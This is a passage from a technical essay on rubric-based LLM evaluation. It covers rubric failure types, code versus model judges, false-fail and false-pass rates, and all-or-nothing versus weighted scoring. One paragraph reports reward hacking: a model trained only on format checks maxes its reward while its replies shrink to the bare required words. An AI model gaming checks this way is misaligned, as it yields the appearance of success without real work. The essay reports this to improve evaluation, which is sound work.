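| Subjective | A word of judgment with nothing to pin it down | "The layout is professional" |
| Ungrounded | The grader lacks the facts or standard needed to check | "Exactly 20 pages", with no page size or font |
| Non-atomic | Several demands in one criterion | Cards, costs, worms, eggs and slots in a single restatement |
| Missing | No criterion checks something the prompt asks for | The titles of the law student's timetables |
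| Rigid | Stricter than the prompt | One set sentence for the starting position |
| Redundant | Two criteria score the same behaviour | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Misaligned | Grades something the task isn't about | A reference list in APA style for a haiku |
| Hackable | Padding earns full marks | Ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Points out of line with importance | More points for the filename than for the decision |

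Rigidity is the main danger for formal criteria, and whether a criterion is rigid depends partly on where its requirement comes from. Aich and colleagues don't count a strict criterion as rigid if the prompt itself imposes the strictness, for instance by naming the exact fields a program expects. By that test, Wingspan's ban on lists is acceptable, but its set restatement is rigid.

Several of the other failures come down to habits of phrasing.

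A rubric should make clear when an example is only an example. In a CL-bench rubric for a recipe assistant, one criterion requires a polite refusal to use dairy and adds that the response "could state" a certain apology. Another requires US units and adds that the recipe "should use" cups and spoons. A judge can treat the apology as one possibility among many, but might reasonably fail a recipe that uses ounces, even though ounces are US units. It is safer to write the requirement as a complete sentence and then add, separately, that other wordings are acceptable.

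Each criterion should test one requirement. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, required this of its expert writers, and also required that most readers should agree on whether an answer meets the criterion. Combining requirements is tempting because the resulting criterion looks more important. When Aich and colleagues merged criteria, the merged versions scored as more relevant to the task only because each one covered more of it.

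Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how bundling several requirements into one criterion affects scores. They took a medical benchmark that gives partial credit, split its bundled criteria into equal parts and regraded the same answers. In the conversations with an affected criterion, splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points. Splitting criteria that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8.4 points with one grader and by 15.9 with another. The six models they compared kept the same ranking.

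Under CL-bench's strict rule the arithmetic is different. Let *a* and *b* be 1 or 0 for two demands. A criterion that requires both has the value

*a* × *b*,

which is what two separate criteria contribute to the product anyway. Splitting it leaves the task score alone, provided the judge is consistent, and shows which half failed. A criterion that requires at least one of them has the value

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

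and splitting that one turns a choice into two obligations. Wingspan's tally criterion gives "eggs or worms" as its example. A tidy-minded editor who split it into one criterion for eggs and another for worms would make the test harder.

A rubric should also penalize each fault only once. Zhong and colleagues describe an assembly task whose documents specify a 12-step workflow. The rubric requires the fasteners at Step 7, a spin test by hand at Step 8 and, if the wobble persists, a blueprint check at Step 10. One answer gave the spacer its own step, while a passing answer included it in Step 6. This moved every later step number by one, so the answer failed all three criteria. It had more serious problems, including letting a trainee use an impact driver on the bolts, but the numbering made it look worse than it was. A criterion requiring the fasteners after the housing and before the spin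 test would check the order without depending on step numbers. Aich and colleagues suggest checking for overlap by removing one criterion and seeing whether the rubric still evaluates the same things.

A rubric that includes a formal requirement must also include any exceptions given in the prompt. In a CL-bench task about another board game, the system prompt specifies a summary in exactly ten single-sentence points that "doesn't need to be comprehensive or overly detailed". GPT-5.2 followed the format but failed for leaving out details of combat, elements and monster behaviour, even though the prompt allowed a less detailed summary. CL-bench's judge can't detect this conflict because it isn't given the prompt.

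For the same reason, copying an exception into the criterion isn't always enough. The Wingspan limit of five to seven sentences doesn't apply if the user specifically requests more detail. A judge who can't read the request can't decide whether "simulate turns" counts as asking for more detail, so the rubric writer has to decide, and then either drop the limit for this task or state in the criterion that the exception doesn't apply.

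### How far to trust the list

Aich and colleagues built RIFT, a list of ways rubrics fail, from 85 rubrics and 255 expert annotations. In the first of four rounds, three experts wrote free-form criticisms of each rubric, and GPT-5.2 grouped these into candidate failures for the experts to revise. Later rounds tested the list on new rubrics until it stopped changing in any important way.

They then damaged good rubrics on purpose. Starting from 60 rubrics by human experts, they introduced eight of the nine failures at various levels of severity, which produced 720 damaged versions. For the "missing" failure they simply deleted criteria, and a model made the other seven kinds of change. (They tested the weighting failure separately.) For each version they computed 17 measurements, such as the number of criteria and their relevance to the task. One of these is an old statistic from personnel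 testing, the content validity ratio. If *n* out of *N* experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2),

so it runs from −1 to 1. With five experts, three votes give 0.2 and two give −0.2. The experts here were personas played by GPT-5.5.

Making half of a rubric's criteria rigid sharply lowered the average ratio (an effect size of −2.04, where 0.8 is usually called large). A simple classifier using the changes in all 17 measurements identified the failure correctly 75.0% of the time when half the criteria were damaged. Claude Opus 4.8, shown each rubric and asked to identify the failure, was correct 56.7% of the time, and it classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

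The failures are therefore distinct enough to tell apart, although the classifier sometimes confused similar ones, such as "rigid" and "misaligned". The result doesn't show how often they occur in real rubrics or how many wrong verdicts they cause. The classifier also had an advantage over rubric writers because it compared each damaged rubric with its clean original.

Asking a model to find the flaws in a draft is a poor substitute. Dixit and Hosseini applied an older, eight-part version of RIFT to 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of them as misaligned or rigid, and a majority of five models flagged 55.9%. But pairs of models hardly agreed on which criteria had which flaw, with average agreement between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the flaw (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The same models agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether answers met the criteria. The vote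 on what is essential seems more useful to borrow, and a writer can hold it with five colleagues instead of five personas.

### Deciding on a formal criterion

A writer can put these checks into a short procedure:

1. Find the words in the request, system prompt or documents that make the demand, and copy any exceptions. If there are none, ask a second expert what the task requires, without mentioning the demand.
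2. If the second expert doesn't think of it either, add the demand to the prompt or drop it.
3. Name the person or program that will use the result, and what goes wrong without it. If there is no such use, keep the criterion only to test whether the model follows an instruction, and label it as formal.
4. Write the loosest wording that serves the use, with one demand per criterion.
5. Try it on a correct answer in an unexpected form and on a wrong answer in the expected form. Rewrite it if the first fails because of its form, or if the rubric as a whole passes the second.

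The writer should drop the exact restatement from the Wingspan rubric. Nothing in the request or system prompt asks for it, and a second expert probably wouldn't think of it, because the beginner had just typed the same facts. A restatement does show that the model read the position correctly, but another criterion already requires the plan to start from three birds, three worms and no eggs, and a misreading would show up in the tally. If the researchers who use FrameContext read its answers without the questions beside them, they do need a restatement. They should then ask for one in the system prompt, and the rubric should accept the facts in any wording.

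The tally does better. "Simulate turns" arguably implies it, although it would be fairer to add a few words to the prompt. The use is clear, because the beginner is learning how the costs work. What needs fixing is the wording, which gives a missing tally and a wrong one the same verdict. Two criteria would separate them:

- After each turn, the response makes clear how many eggs and worms remain. Any wording is acceptable, and "spend your last egg" counts as zero eggs.
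- Every number of eggs or worms that the response does give follows from the previous number and the action taken.

A missing tally fails only the first of these, and a wrong sum fails only the second. GPT-5.1's answer passes both but would still score zero, because it has ten sentences and omits where the birds go.

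## Checking each criterion: code, model judges and their errors

GPT-5.1's Wingspan plan has ten sentences, but the system prompt allows only seven. A short program can catch this without a language model, almost instantly and with the same result every time. It can't tell whether a plan breaks the rules of the game or whether the tone is friendly, so a model judge grades those criteria. Judges make two kinds of error. A false fail is a verdict of "not met" on a criterion the answer meets, and a false pass is a verdict of "met" on one it doesn't.

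### What a program can check

Code is the better checker when a rule can settle the criterion from the answer's text alone. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". A small model replied, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Code can count the sentences and find the four e's in the second one, so only the grammar needs a judge.

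*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for longer texts. In this benchmark, a model drafts a document from an outline, with separate requirements for each section. Code checks the headings, the language, upper or lower case, the number of emojis and how often a given word appears. A judge checks whether each section covers the required content. The judge also checks tables and lists, because a requirement might be for a table comparing lymphatic and blood vessels, and counting columns doesn't show whether the table makes that comparison.

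In the Wingspan rubric, code could check the sentence count and the ban on lists. It could also check the tally of eggs and worms if the system prompt fixed a format for it, such as "eggs: 2, worms: 2" at the end of each turn. A fixed format would make the check more reliable, but it would also add another formal requirement that the model could fail to meet.

Judges can be surprisingly poor at form. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested four of them on single criteria that other judges had disagreed about. On formal criteria, accuracy ran from 67.0% for GPT-4o to 87.5% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On criteria about the order of things, which matter a lot in procedural tasks, GPT-4o managed 61.3%. Pan and colleagues suggest rule-based checks for format. (The weakness isn't universal, though: o3-mini did better on form than on content.)

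Programs can miss violations. A check for bullets and numbers would have passed Kimi K2's cast list, which has neither. Models can also learn to satisfy a program and do little else. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tasks that rewarded it only for passing such checks. The reward reached its maximum, while the median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. Some replies contained little more than the required words. When the reward also included a judge's verdicts on content, the median stayed above 380 words.

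Code can also run first and leave the judge only the items it can't settle. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a check of bibliography entries in which exact or normalized matching settled 94.1% of the fields. A human annotator reviewed 521 of the fields left to the judge and found the judge somewhat harsh. For instance, it treated the preprint and the published version of the same work as a mismatch, where the annotator saw a partial match. The ranking of the models didn't change when only the fields settled by code were counted. A similar result would be less reassuring for a procedural task, because the criteria that code can check are mostly formal, and a model may meet them while doing badly at the task itself.

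### Counting sentences in code

Even a sentence count depends on decisions that the person who wrote the limit may not have made. Take this short answer, and suppose that the limit is five to seven sentences:

> Start with Lay Eggs, e.g. on your grassland birds. You now have 3 eggs; you also have 3 worms. Then play the birds in this order:
> 1. Forest bird
> 2. Wetland bird
> 3. Grassland bird

Here are three ways to count its sentences in Python:

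```python
import re

def every_mark(text):
    return len(re.findall(r"[.!?]+", text))

def mark_then_capital(text):
    return len(re.findall(r"[.!?]+(?=\s+[A-Z]|\s*$)", text))

def without_list_numbers(text):
    text = re.sub(r"(?m)^\s*\d+\.\s+", "", text)
    return mark_then_capital(text)
```

The first function counts every full stop, exclamation mark and question mark, treating a run such as "?!" as one. The second counts a mark only if a capital letter or the end of the text follows it. The last does the same after deleting the numbers at the start of list items. The table adds three human readers who count in different but defensible ways.

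| Who or what counts | Sentences | Within five to seven? |
|---|---|---|
| `every_mark` | 7 | Yes |
| `mark_then_capital` | 5 | Yes |
| `without_list_numbers` | 2 | No |
| A reader who takes the list as part of the sentence before it | 3 | No |
| The same reader, but splitting at the semicolon | 4 | No |
| A reader who counts each list item separately | 6 | Yes |

`every_mark` gets to seven by counting "e.g." twice and each list number once. `mark_then_capital` doesn't count the abbreviation but still counts the list numbers, so it passes the answer because of a counting error. `without_list_numbers` misses the last sentence, which ends without a full stop. All three would count an extra sentence at "Dr. Lee". The two that look for a capital letter would also miss a sentence break before "3 eggs remain".

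A better sentence splitter fixes the errors caused by abbreviations, but it can't decide whether a list item counts as a sentence, so the prompt should define that. The prompt should also define how semicolons are counted, because a model can stay within any limit by joining its sentences with them. The Wingspan rubric's "Of course!" would count as one of the seven sentences under every rule in the table.

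If the prompt can no longer be changed, the tester can run several counting rules, accept the verdict when they all agree, and have a person review the other cases. GPT-5.1's ten sentences of plain prose would be unlikely to need that review.

### One call or one per criterion

For the criteria that need a model judge, the tester can send the whole rubric in one call, as CL-bench does, or make a separate call for each criterion. Grading ten models three times on CL-bench takes 56,970 calls if each call covers the whole rubric, and 948,210 if each covers one criterion.

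Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared both arrangements at RAND, a research organization. Their "single rubric" method grades everything in one call. Their "list of items" method asks about one item at a time, takes a 0 or a 1 for each, and adds them up. On BioTAQ, a set of 48 biology answers with between 1 and 22 items each, they measured how far the judge's total was from the experts' total on average, as a fraction of the scale:

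| Judge | Whole rubric in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three smaller models did better with separate calls and the two larger ones did slightly worse, though except for Claude 3.5 Haiku the differences are well within the margins of error. On a second set, in which AI agents had tried to order DNA, one call was better for all five judges. Dev and colleagues recommend a single call as the default and suggest trying separate calls for small models or long lists. (Their headline gain of 9 to 25 percentage points is over weaker baseline judges, so it says nothing about this choice.)

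This measure compares total scores, so it is not ideal for all-or-nothing scoring, where it matters which criteria the judge gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose an answer meets 19 of 20 criteria, and the judge wrongly fails one of the 19 and wrongly passes the one the answer missed. The total is still 19, so the measured error is zero despite two wrong verdicts.

Pan and colleagues measured single verdicts and found that separate calls were clearly more accurate. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so that guessing scores 50%. When the judges wrote out their reasons first, GPT-4.1 scored 82.17% with separate calls and 70.44% with one call. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, scored 77.38% and 69.90%. Writing out reasons raised scores by 6.7 to 9.0 points across both arrangements.

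That advantage is probably overstated, because the way Pan and colleagues built the test favors separate calls. Four judges first graded each full rubric in one call, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. This deliberately left the criteria that one-call grading handles badly. For the easier part of the benchmark, the correct label was whatever the same four judges agreed on when they graded one criterion at a time.

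GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with separate calls in one study and much better in the other, so neither result shows which method will work better for a new rubric. A tester with about a hundred hand-graded verdicts can try both methods on them. Grading everything in one call and then rechecking only the criteria marked "not met" saves calls, but it can only raise scores, because it removes false fails and leaves every false pass in place.

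### How often judges are wrong about a single criterion

The hard part of Pan and colleagues' benchmark, 1,452 of its 3,486 cases, consists of criteria that four judges still disagreed on when checking them one at a time. Two stronger models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and set the label if they agreed with each other. On these cases GPT-4o scored 55.97%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.1, which is CL-bench's judge, scored 72.28%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.04%. The highest score, 84.81%, went to o3, which had helped to set the labels. Human annotators agreed with 85.0% of a sample of labels from the whole benchmark, so some verdicts counted as errors may be correct. Judges do much better on an ordinary mix of cases than on these disputed ones.

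Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested four judges on requirements of form, style and structure extracted from real conversations. They paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks. For each pair, a strong model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the requirement and one meant to violate it. The judges wrongly failed 8.9% to 15.1% of the compliant answers and wrongly passed only 0.7% to 1.7% of the violating ones.

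This test's design exaggerates how much more often judges wrongly fail answers than wrongly pass them. A model told to break a rule tends to break it obviously, so judges rarely pass its answer by mistake. Answers that were meant to follow a rule sometimes break it too, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset by hand, so some of the apparent false fails may be correct.

In Goldstein and colleagues' tests of judges, most errors went the other way. Human annotators labelled 305 pairs of a criterion and a response, and found that the response met the criterion in 227. Judges then graded the same pairs. Some saw the whole request and document, while others saw only the part to which the criterion applied. The percentages here come from the counts Goldstein and colleagues published.

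| Judge | Text shown | Pairs accepted (227 valid) | False fails, of 227 | False passes, of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 279 | 22 (10%) | 74 (95%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 292 | 3 (1%) | 68 (87%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 160 | 96 (42%) | 29 (37%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevant part | 238 | 39 (17%) | 50 (64%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Relevant part | 185 | 72 (32%) | 30 (38%) |
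| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant part | 266 | 6 (3%) | 45 (58%) |

The judges accepted nearly everything when they were shown a whole document. Gemma judged 77% of the pairs correctly, but a judge that always said "met" would have been correct on 74%. Goldstein and colleagues think that a judge shown the whole document mostly fails to find the relevant passage. Showing Gemma only that passage cut its false passes by a third, but it still accepted more than half of the responses it should have rejected. Qwen2.5-32B changed from lenient to harsh when given the shorter text. The sample wasn't random, because Goldstein and colleagues balanced it partly by that judge's verdicts, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary grading.

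If a criterion concerns only turn two of a board-game plan, the judge could receive just the sentences about that turn. The judge needs the whole answer for criteria about the minimum number of turns, or about whether each turn's tally follows from the previous one.

Partly met criteria are another source of false passes. Lee and colleagues had annotators label 653 criteria as met, partly met or not met, and most of their judges labelled the partly met ones "met" more often than either alternative. Each of those labels is a false pass under a rule like CL-bench's, which counts a criterion only if the answer fully satisfies it. The best judge in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right label 85.8% of the time. Since 555 of the 653 criteria were met, a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%.

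(That comparison is a bit unkind. The judges also lost points for confusing "partly met" with "not met", which makes no difference to a yes-or-no rubric. On a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, the judges did far better than a constant "met" would.)

Lee and colleagues also asked each judge the same questions five times with some randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its label at least once on 2.9% of the criteria, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning did so on 14.7% and a small Llama model on 35.4%. With the randomness turned off, reordering or reformatting the criteria changed 2.9% to 10.5% of the labels. The changes went in both directions, so they affect a single answer's result more than they affect an average.

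A model judge may be too strict or too lenient, and no general rule predicts which. Published tests can hide the direction of a judge's errors by reporting a single accuracy figure, which combines both kinds. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, reports them separately. Its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%. This means the judge failed 15% of the answers that deserved to pass and passed 3% of those that deserved to fail.

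### How small errors add up

Under the strict rule, a flawless answer passes only if the judge gets every criterion right. Let *f* be the false-fail rate, the chance that the judge fails a criterion that the answer meets. The judge gets one such criterion right with probability 1 − *f*. If its errors on different criteria are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the answer passes all *n* criteria with probability

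(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Criteria in the rubric | *f* = 1% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (the Wingspan task) | 90% | 80% | 57% |
| 20 (about average for a procedural task in CL-bench) | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 59 (the longest procedural rubric) | 55% | 30% | 5% |

Even a judge that wrongly fails only 2% of met criteria would fail a third of all flawless answers to a typical procedural task. The judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose for their main experiments wrongly fails 11.5% of met criteria, and at that rate only 9% of flawless answers would pass.

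Errors are probably not independent. A judge that misreads the tally on turn two may wrongly fail several criteria at once, and clustered errors affect fewer answers than the same number spread out. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of passing lies between 1 − *nf* (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − *f*. For 20 criteria and a 1% error rate, the range is 80% to 99%. At 5%, it is 0% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful, so a tester with such a judge needs to measure the effect on whole answers directly.

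The more criteria a rubric has, the more likely a judge's errors are to fail a correct answer. In CL-bench, empirical tasks average 13.7 criteria and procedural tasks average 20.1. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a flawless answer passes 76% of the time with 13.7 criteria and 67% of the time with 20.1. Part of any difference in pass rates between the two categories could therefore come from the judge.

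False passes work the other way, and they matter most for near misses, the answers that fail by exactly one criterion. If *g* is the false-pass rate, a near miss passes when the judge overlooks its one fault and gets everything else right, with probability

*g*(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two kinds of error can cancel in the overall score. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers to tasks with 20 criteria each, 20 answers are flawless, 20 have one fault, and 60 have ten or more. If the judge has Gemma's error rates from the last row of the table of judges, about 3% for false fails and 58% for false passes, roughly 12 of the flawless answers pass, along with 7 of those with one fault and practically none of the rest. The measured pass rate is 19%, very close to the true 20%, even though more than a third of the passing answers are faulty and 8 of the 20 flawless ones fail.

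### The evidence for CL-bench's judge

To check GPT-5.1's grading, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3-Max grade as well, and found over 90% raw agreement between GPT-5.1 and the other judges. In the review of 100 answers, annotators accepted over 90% of GPT-5.1's judgments. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.1 is a highly reliable judge with no noticeable bias towards its own answers.

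Neither figure is specified as per task or per criterion. The judge returns both a list of verdicts and an overall score, so either reading is possible, and the two lead to very different conclusions.

Suppose that the agreement is per task. Most answers fail, so two judges will often agree by luck. If each passes 20% of answers at random, both pass an answer 4% of the time and both fail it 64% of the time, for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judges fill:

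κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.69 is decent but less impressive than "over 90%" sounds. A similar raw figure produced a higher kappa in *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 90.8% of 997 responses, for a kappa of 0.857, because chance agreement was only about 36%.

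Two judges that agree on 90% of tasks can also differ by up to 10 points in their pass rates. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only 2.6 points in the published results. To rule out a bias by GPT-5.1 towards its own answers, Dou and colleagues would need to show how many of its answers, and how many of other models' answers, each judge passed.

If the agreement is per criterion, the kappa is about the same. In the later run by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1's answers met about 76% of the criteria, which gives a chance agreement of 64% and a kappa of 0.73. But the effect on the strict score could be far worse. If the judge had a 10% chance of wrongly failing each met criterion, independently of the others, only 17% of flawless answers would pass a rubric with 17 criteria.

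The hand check has similar problems. At the ten models' average solving rate, a random 100 answers would include about 17 passes. A judge that failed everything would agree with GPT-5.1 on the other 83. If exactly 10 of the 100 overall scores were wrong, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 7% (all ten were false passes) to 27% (all ten were false fails). The annotators also saw GPT-5.1's reasons, and it is easier to accept a plausible explanation than to find its mistake. For example, both disputed Wingspan verdicts, on tone and on the tally, look reasonable until one rereads the criteria.

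Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share a mistake, such as grading too harshly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on seven sets of criteria that use a graded scale. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. In one set of essays, the human labels put 36.3% of the cases in the top two levels, but none of the five judges in one comparison put more than 4.2% there. Noisy labels could explain some of this, and yes-or-no criteria may behave differently.

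An experiment by Pan and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge matters. Three judges graded the same answers from one small model, each with the full rubric in one call and no written reasons. The answers met 80% of the criteria according to GPT-4o, but 55% according to GPT-5.1. When the judges used separate calls and wrote reasons, the gap between the highest and lowest judge shrank from 25 points to 12. CL-bench falls between these two setups, using one call with written reasons.

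Dou and colleagues' evidence shows that GPT-5.1 is grading the answers rather than guessing, but it doesn't show that a score of 23.7% is accurate to within a few points, or whether the score is more likely to be too high or too low.

### Auditing the verdicts

Anyone who runs a rubric test can find out more with a few days of hand checking:

1. Draw failed answers at random and list the criteria that the judge marked "not met". Begin with the near misses, where a single verdict decides the result. An answer with several unmet criteria has failed wrongly only if all of those verdicts are wrong.
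2. Give a person who knows the subject the prompt, the context, the answer and the deciding criterion. Hide the judge's verdict and its reasons, and mix in some criteria that the judge marked "met", so that the checker can't guess.
3. Draw passed answers too, and recheck every criterion in them, since one overlooked fault is enough to make the pass wrong.
4. Have a second person repeat part of the work. Where two careful people disagree, record the criterion as unclear and send it back to the rubric writer instead of counting it against the judge.
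5. Report the false-fail rate and the false-pass rate separately, with the number of verdicts behind each, and say how many whole answers changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail.

The error rates have to be calculated, because the false-fail rate differs from the share of "not met" verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a judge gives 7,500 "met" and 2,500 "not met" verdicts, and a person rechecks a random 200 of each. If 20 of the rechecked "not met" verdicts are wrong (10%), that implies about 250 false fails in total. If 6 of the rechecked "met" verdicts are wrong (3%), that implies about 225 false passes.

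- The answers really meet 7,500 − 225 + 250 = 7,525 criteria, so the false-fail rate is 250 / 7,525, or 3.3%.
- They really miss 2,500 − 250 + 225 = 2,475, so the false-pass rate is 225 / 2,475, or 9.1%.

With 20 criteria and independent errors, a false-fail rate of 3.3% fails about half of all flawless answers.

Rechecking a small sample of verdicts can't rule out a false-fail rate high enough to matter. If a person rechecks 100 verdicts on criteria that an answer meets and finds no errors, the true false-fail rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). A judge with that rate would fail 46% of flawless answers to a 20-criterion task. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

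## Combining the verdicts: all-or-nothing, weighted and gated scores

Even if every verdict is right, the tester needs a rule for turning them into a score. GPT-5.1's Wingspan plan met six of its eleven criteria and missed three, with two in dispute. Depending on the rule, the plan scores zero, earns somewhat more than half the marks, or passes for its logic and gets a separate mark for its presentation.

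### Three rules for the same verdicts

CL-bench's all-or-nothing score is the product of the verdicts, *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ, where each *v* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

A weighted rule gives each criterion a weight *w*ᵢ and takes the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

weighted score = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

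With equal weights, this is simply the share of criteria met. A gated rule separates the content criteria from the formal ones and reports two results:

logic = the product of the verdicts on the content criteria

form = the share of the formal criteria met

It seems reasonable to class five of the Wingspan rubric's criteria as content: a concrete sequence of turns (number 0), the fewest turns possible (1), all three birds played from the stated position (2), one action per turn (3) and turns counted correctly (8). The other six are formal: the restatement (4), the sentence count (5), the ban on lists (6), the tone (7), the placement of each card (9) and the tally (10). This table gives ranges because the verdicts on tone and the tally are disputed.

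| Rule | Result for GPT-5.1's plan |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 |
| Weighted, all criteria equal | 6/11 to 8/11 (55% to 73%) |
| Weighted, content criteria counting three times as much as formal ones | 16/21 to 18/21 (76% to 86%) |
| Gated | Logic: pass. Form: 1/6 to 3/6 (17% to 50%) |

The plan passes on logic only if the tester classes criterion 9 as form. A tester who grades against the rulebook, where a card's placement determines its cost, would class it as content, and the plan would fail. A gate therefore leaves open what counts as form, but the tester can decide that before seeing any answers.

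Weights make no difference under all-or-nothing scoring, because a zero on even a trivial criterion makes the whole score zero. A tester who thinks a criterion is unimportant can only remove it.

### The case for failing the whole answer

A procedure with one missing step may be useless or dangerous. CL-bench's drone workflow met two of its four criteria, so equal weights would give a score of 50% to a plan for flying hazardous material without airspace clearance.

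Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about investment banking in *BankerToolBench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks of the kind junior bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet that models a merger. They write that in high-skill work, "outputs do not fail locally—they fail all at once". In one merger model, an agent running on GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses, which inflated the combined company's revenue.

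A fatal error can lower a weighted score only slightly when the rubric is long. Lau and colleagues' rubrics average 150 criteria, with weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. In a rubric of that length, an answer that misses one criterion of weight 10 loses at most 10/159 of the marks, or about 6%, even if all the other criteria have a weight of 1.

Short rubrics can have the same problem. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 123 financial research tasks. One task asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the US and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue in 2025. The rubric gives 20 points for the right sources, 50 for the right figures, 10 for adding up Meta's four quarters, 10 for the division and 10 for reporting the answer, 72.45%. An agent that did everything correctly up to the division, but then divided incorrectly, would score 80 out of 100 despite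 its wrong answer.

Partial credit can also give a high score to an agent that does none of the work. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a full financial model from a workbook of inputs and instructions. They estimate that an agent returning the workbook unchanged would score about 50%, because many of the criteria concern structure and format.

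In *MMCL-Bench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar floor in context learning from images and video. When they removed the teaching material from a subset of tasks, GPT-5.4 with reasoning solved none of them but still met 41.4% of the criteria. With the material, it solved 37.5% of the tasks and met 79.3% of the criteria. On these tasks, a model could meet about 41% of the criteria without seeing the rules, so a pass rate at that level need not reflect partial understanding of them.

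### The case for partial credit

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer fails if it misses any criterion, even one that the rubric writer added as an afterthought. A strict score is easier to defend when the rubric has been through a review like Wang and colleagues', in which reviewers had to keep out requirements about sources, format and intermediate results that weren't in the prompt.

All-or-nothing scoring isn't practical for a very long rubric. Lau and colleagues' judge wrongly fails 6.7% of the criteria that a deliverable meets. If those errors were independent, almost no flawless deliverable would pass all 150 criteria.

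Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LegalScope*, saw what excessive strictness does to scores while designing a test of legal argument. Models argued for or against a court's treatment of an issue in a real Chinese case. A judge model scored each argument from 0 to 4 on the relevance of its citations, its adherence to the facts and instructions, and the validity of its reasoning. These are scales, not yes-or-no criteria, but the designers still had to decide how much an omission should cost. They tried three versions of the rubric and compared the results with one lawyer's scores for the same 200 answers:

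| Version of the rubric | Judge's average, out of 100 | Lawyer's average | Share of all judge scores that were 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial checklist | 76.8 | 75.5 | 79.8% |
| Strict regrade | 56.3 | 75.5 | 40.0% |
| Recalibrated | 71.3 | 75.5 | 70.2% |

The strict version penalized ordinary omissions so heavily that its average score was 19 points below the lawyer's. The recalibrated version still strictly caps the scores of answers that argue the wrong side, can't be read or don't respond to the question, but gives other answers partial credit for usable analysis. This is close to a gate with looser conditions for passing.

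The initial checklist came closest to the lawyer's average score, but Han and colleagues replaced it because strong models were nearing the top of the scale. A close average is weak evidence of sound scoring. On individual answers, the automatic case scores correlated at only 0.312 with two lawyers' scores.

### From 76% of criteria to 23% of tasks

The choice of rule has a large effect on CL-bench's numbers. In the run by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 met 76.01% of the criteria and passed 22.55% of the tasks. If every criterion had the same chance *p* of being met, independently of the others, an answer would pass all *n* criteria with probability

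*p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.76 and an average of 16.6 criteria per task, that is about 1%. The real pass rate is more than twenty times as high, so the unmet criteria must be concentrated in some answers.

About 7,580 of the 31,592 criteria were unmet, and about 1,470 of the 1,899 tasks failed, so the average failed answer missed about five criteria and met roughly 69% of its criteria. Some clustering of unmet criteria is to be expected, because tasks differ in difficulty and a single misreading can violate several criteria. Overlapping criteria add to the clustering, as in the assembly task where one extra step made the numbering of all the later steps wrong.

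If failures were independent, a model would need to meet about 96% of the criteria to pass half of the tasks:

0.5^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.96.

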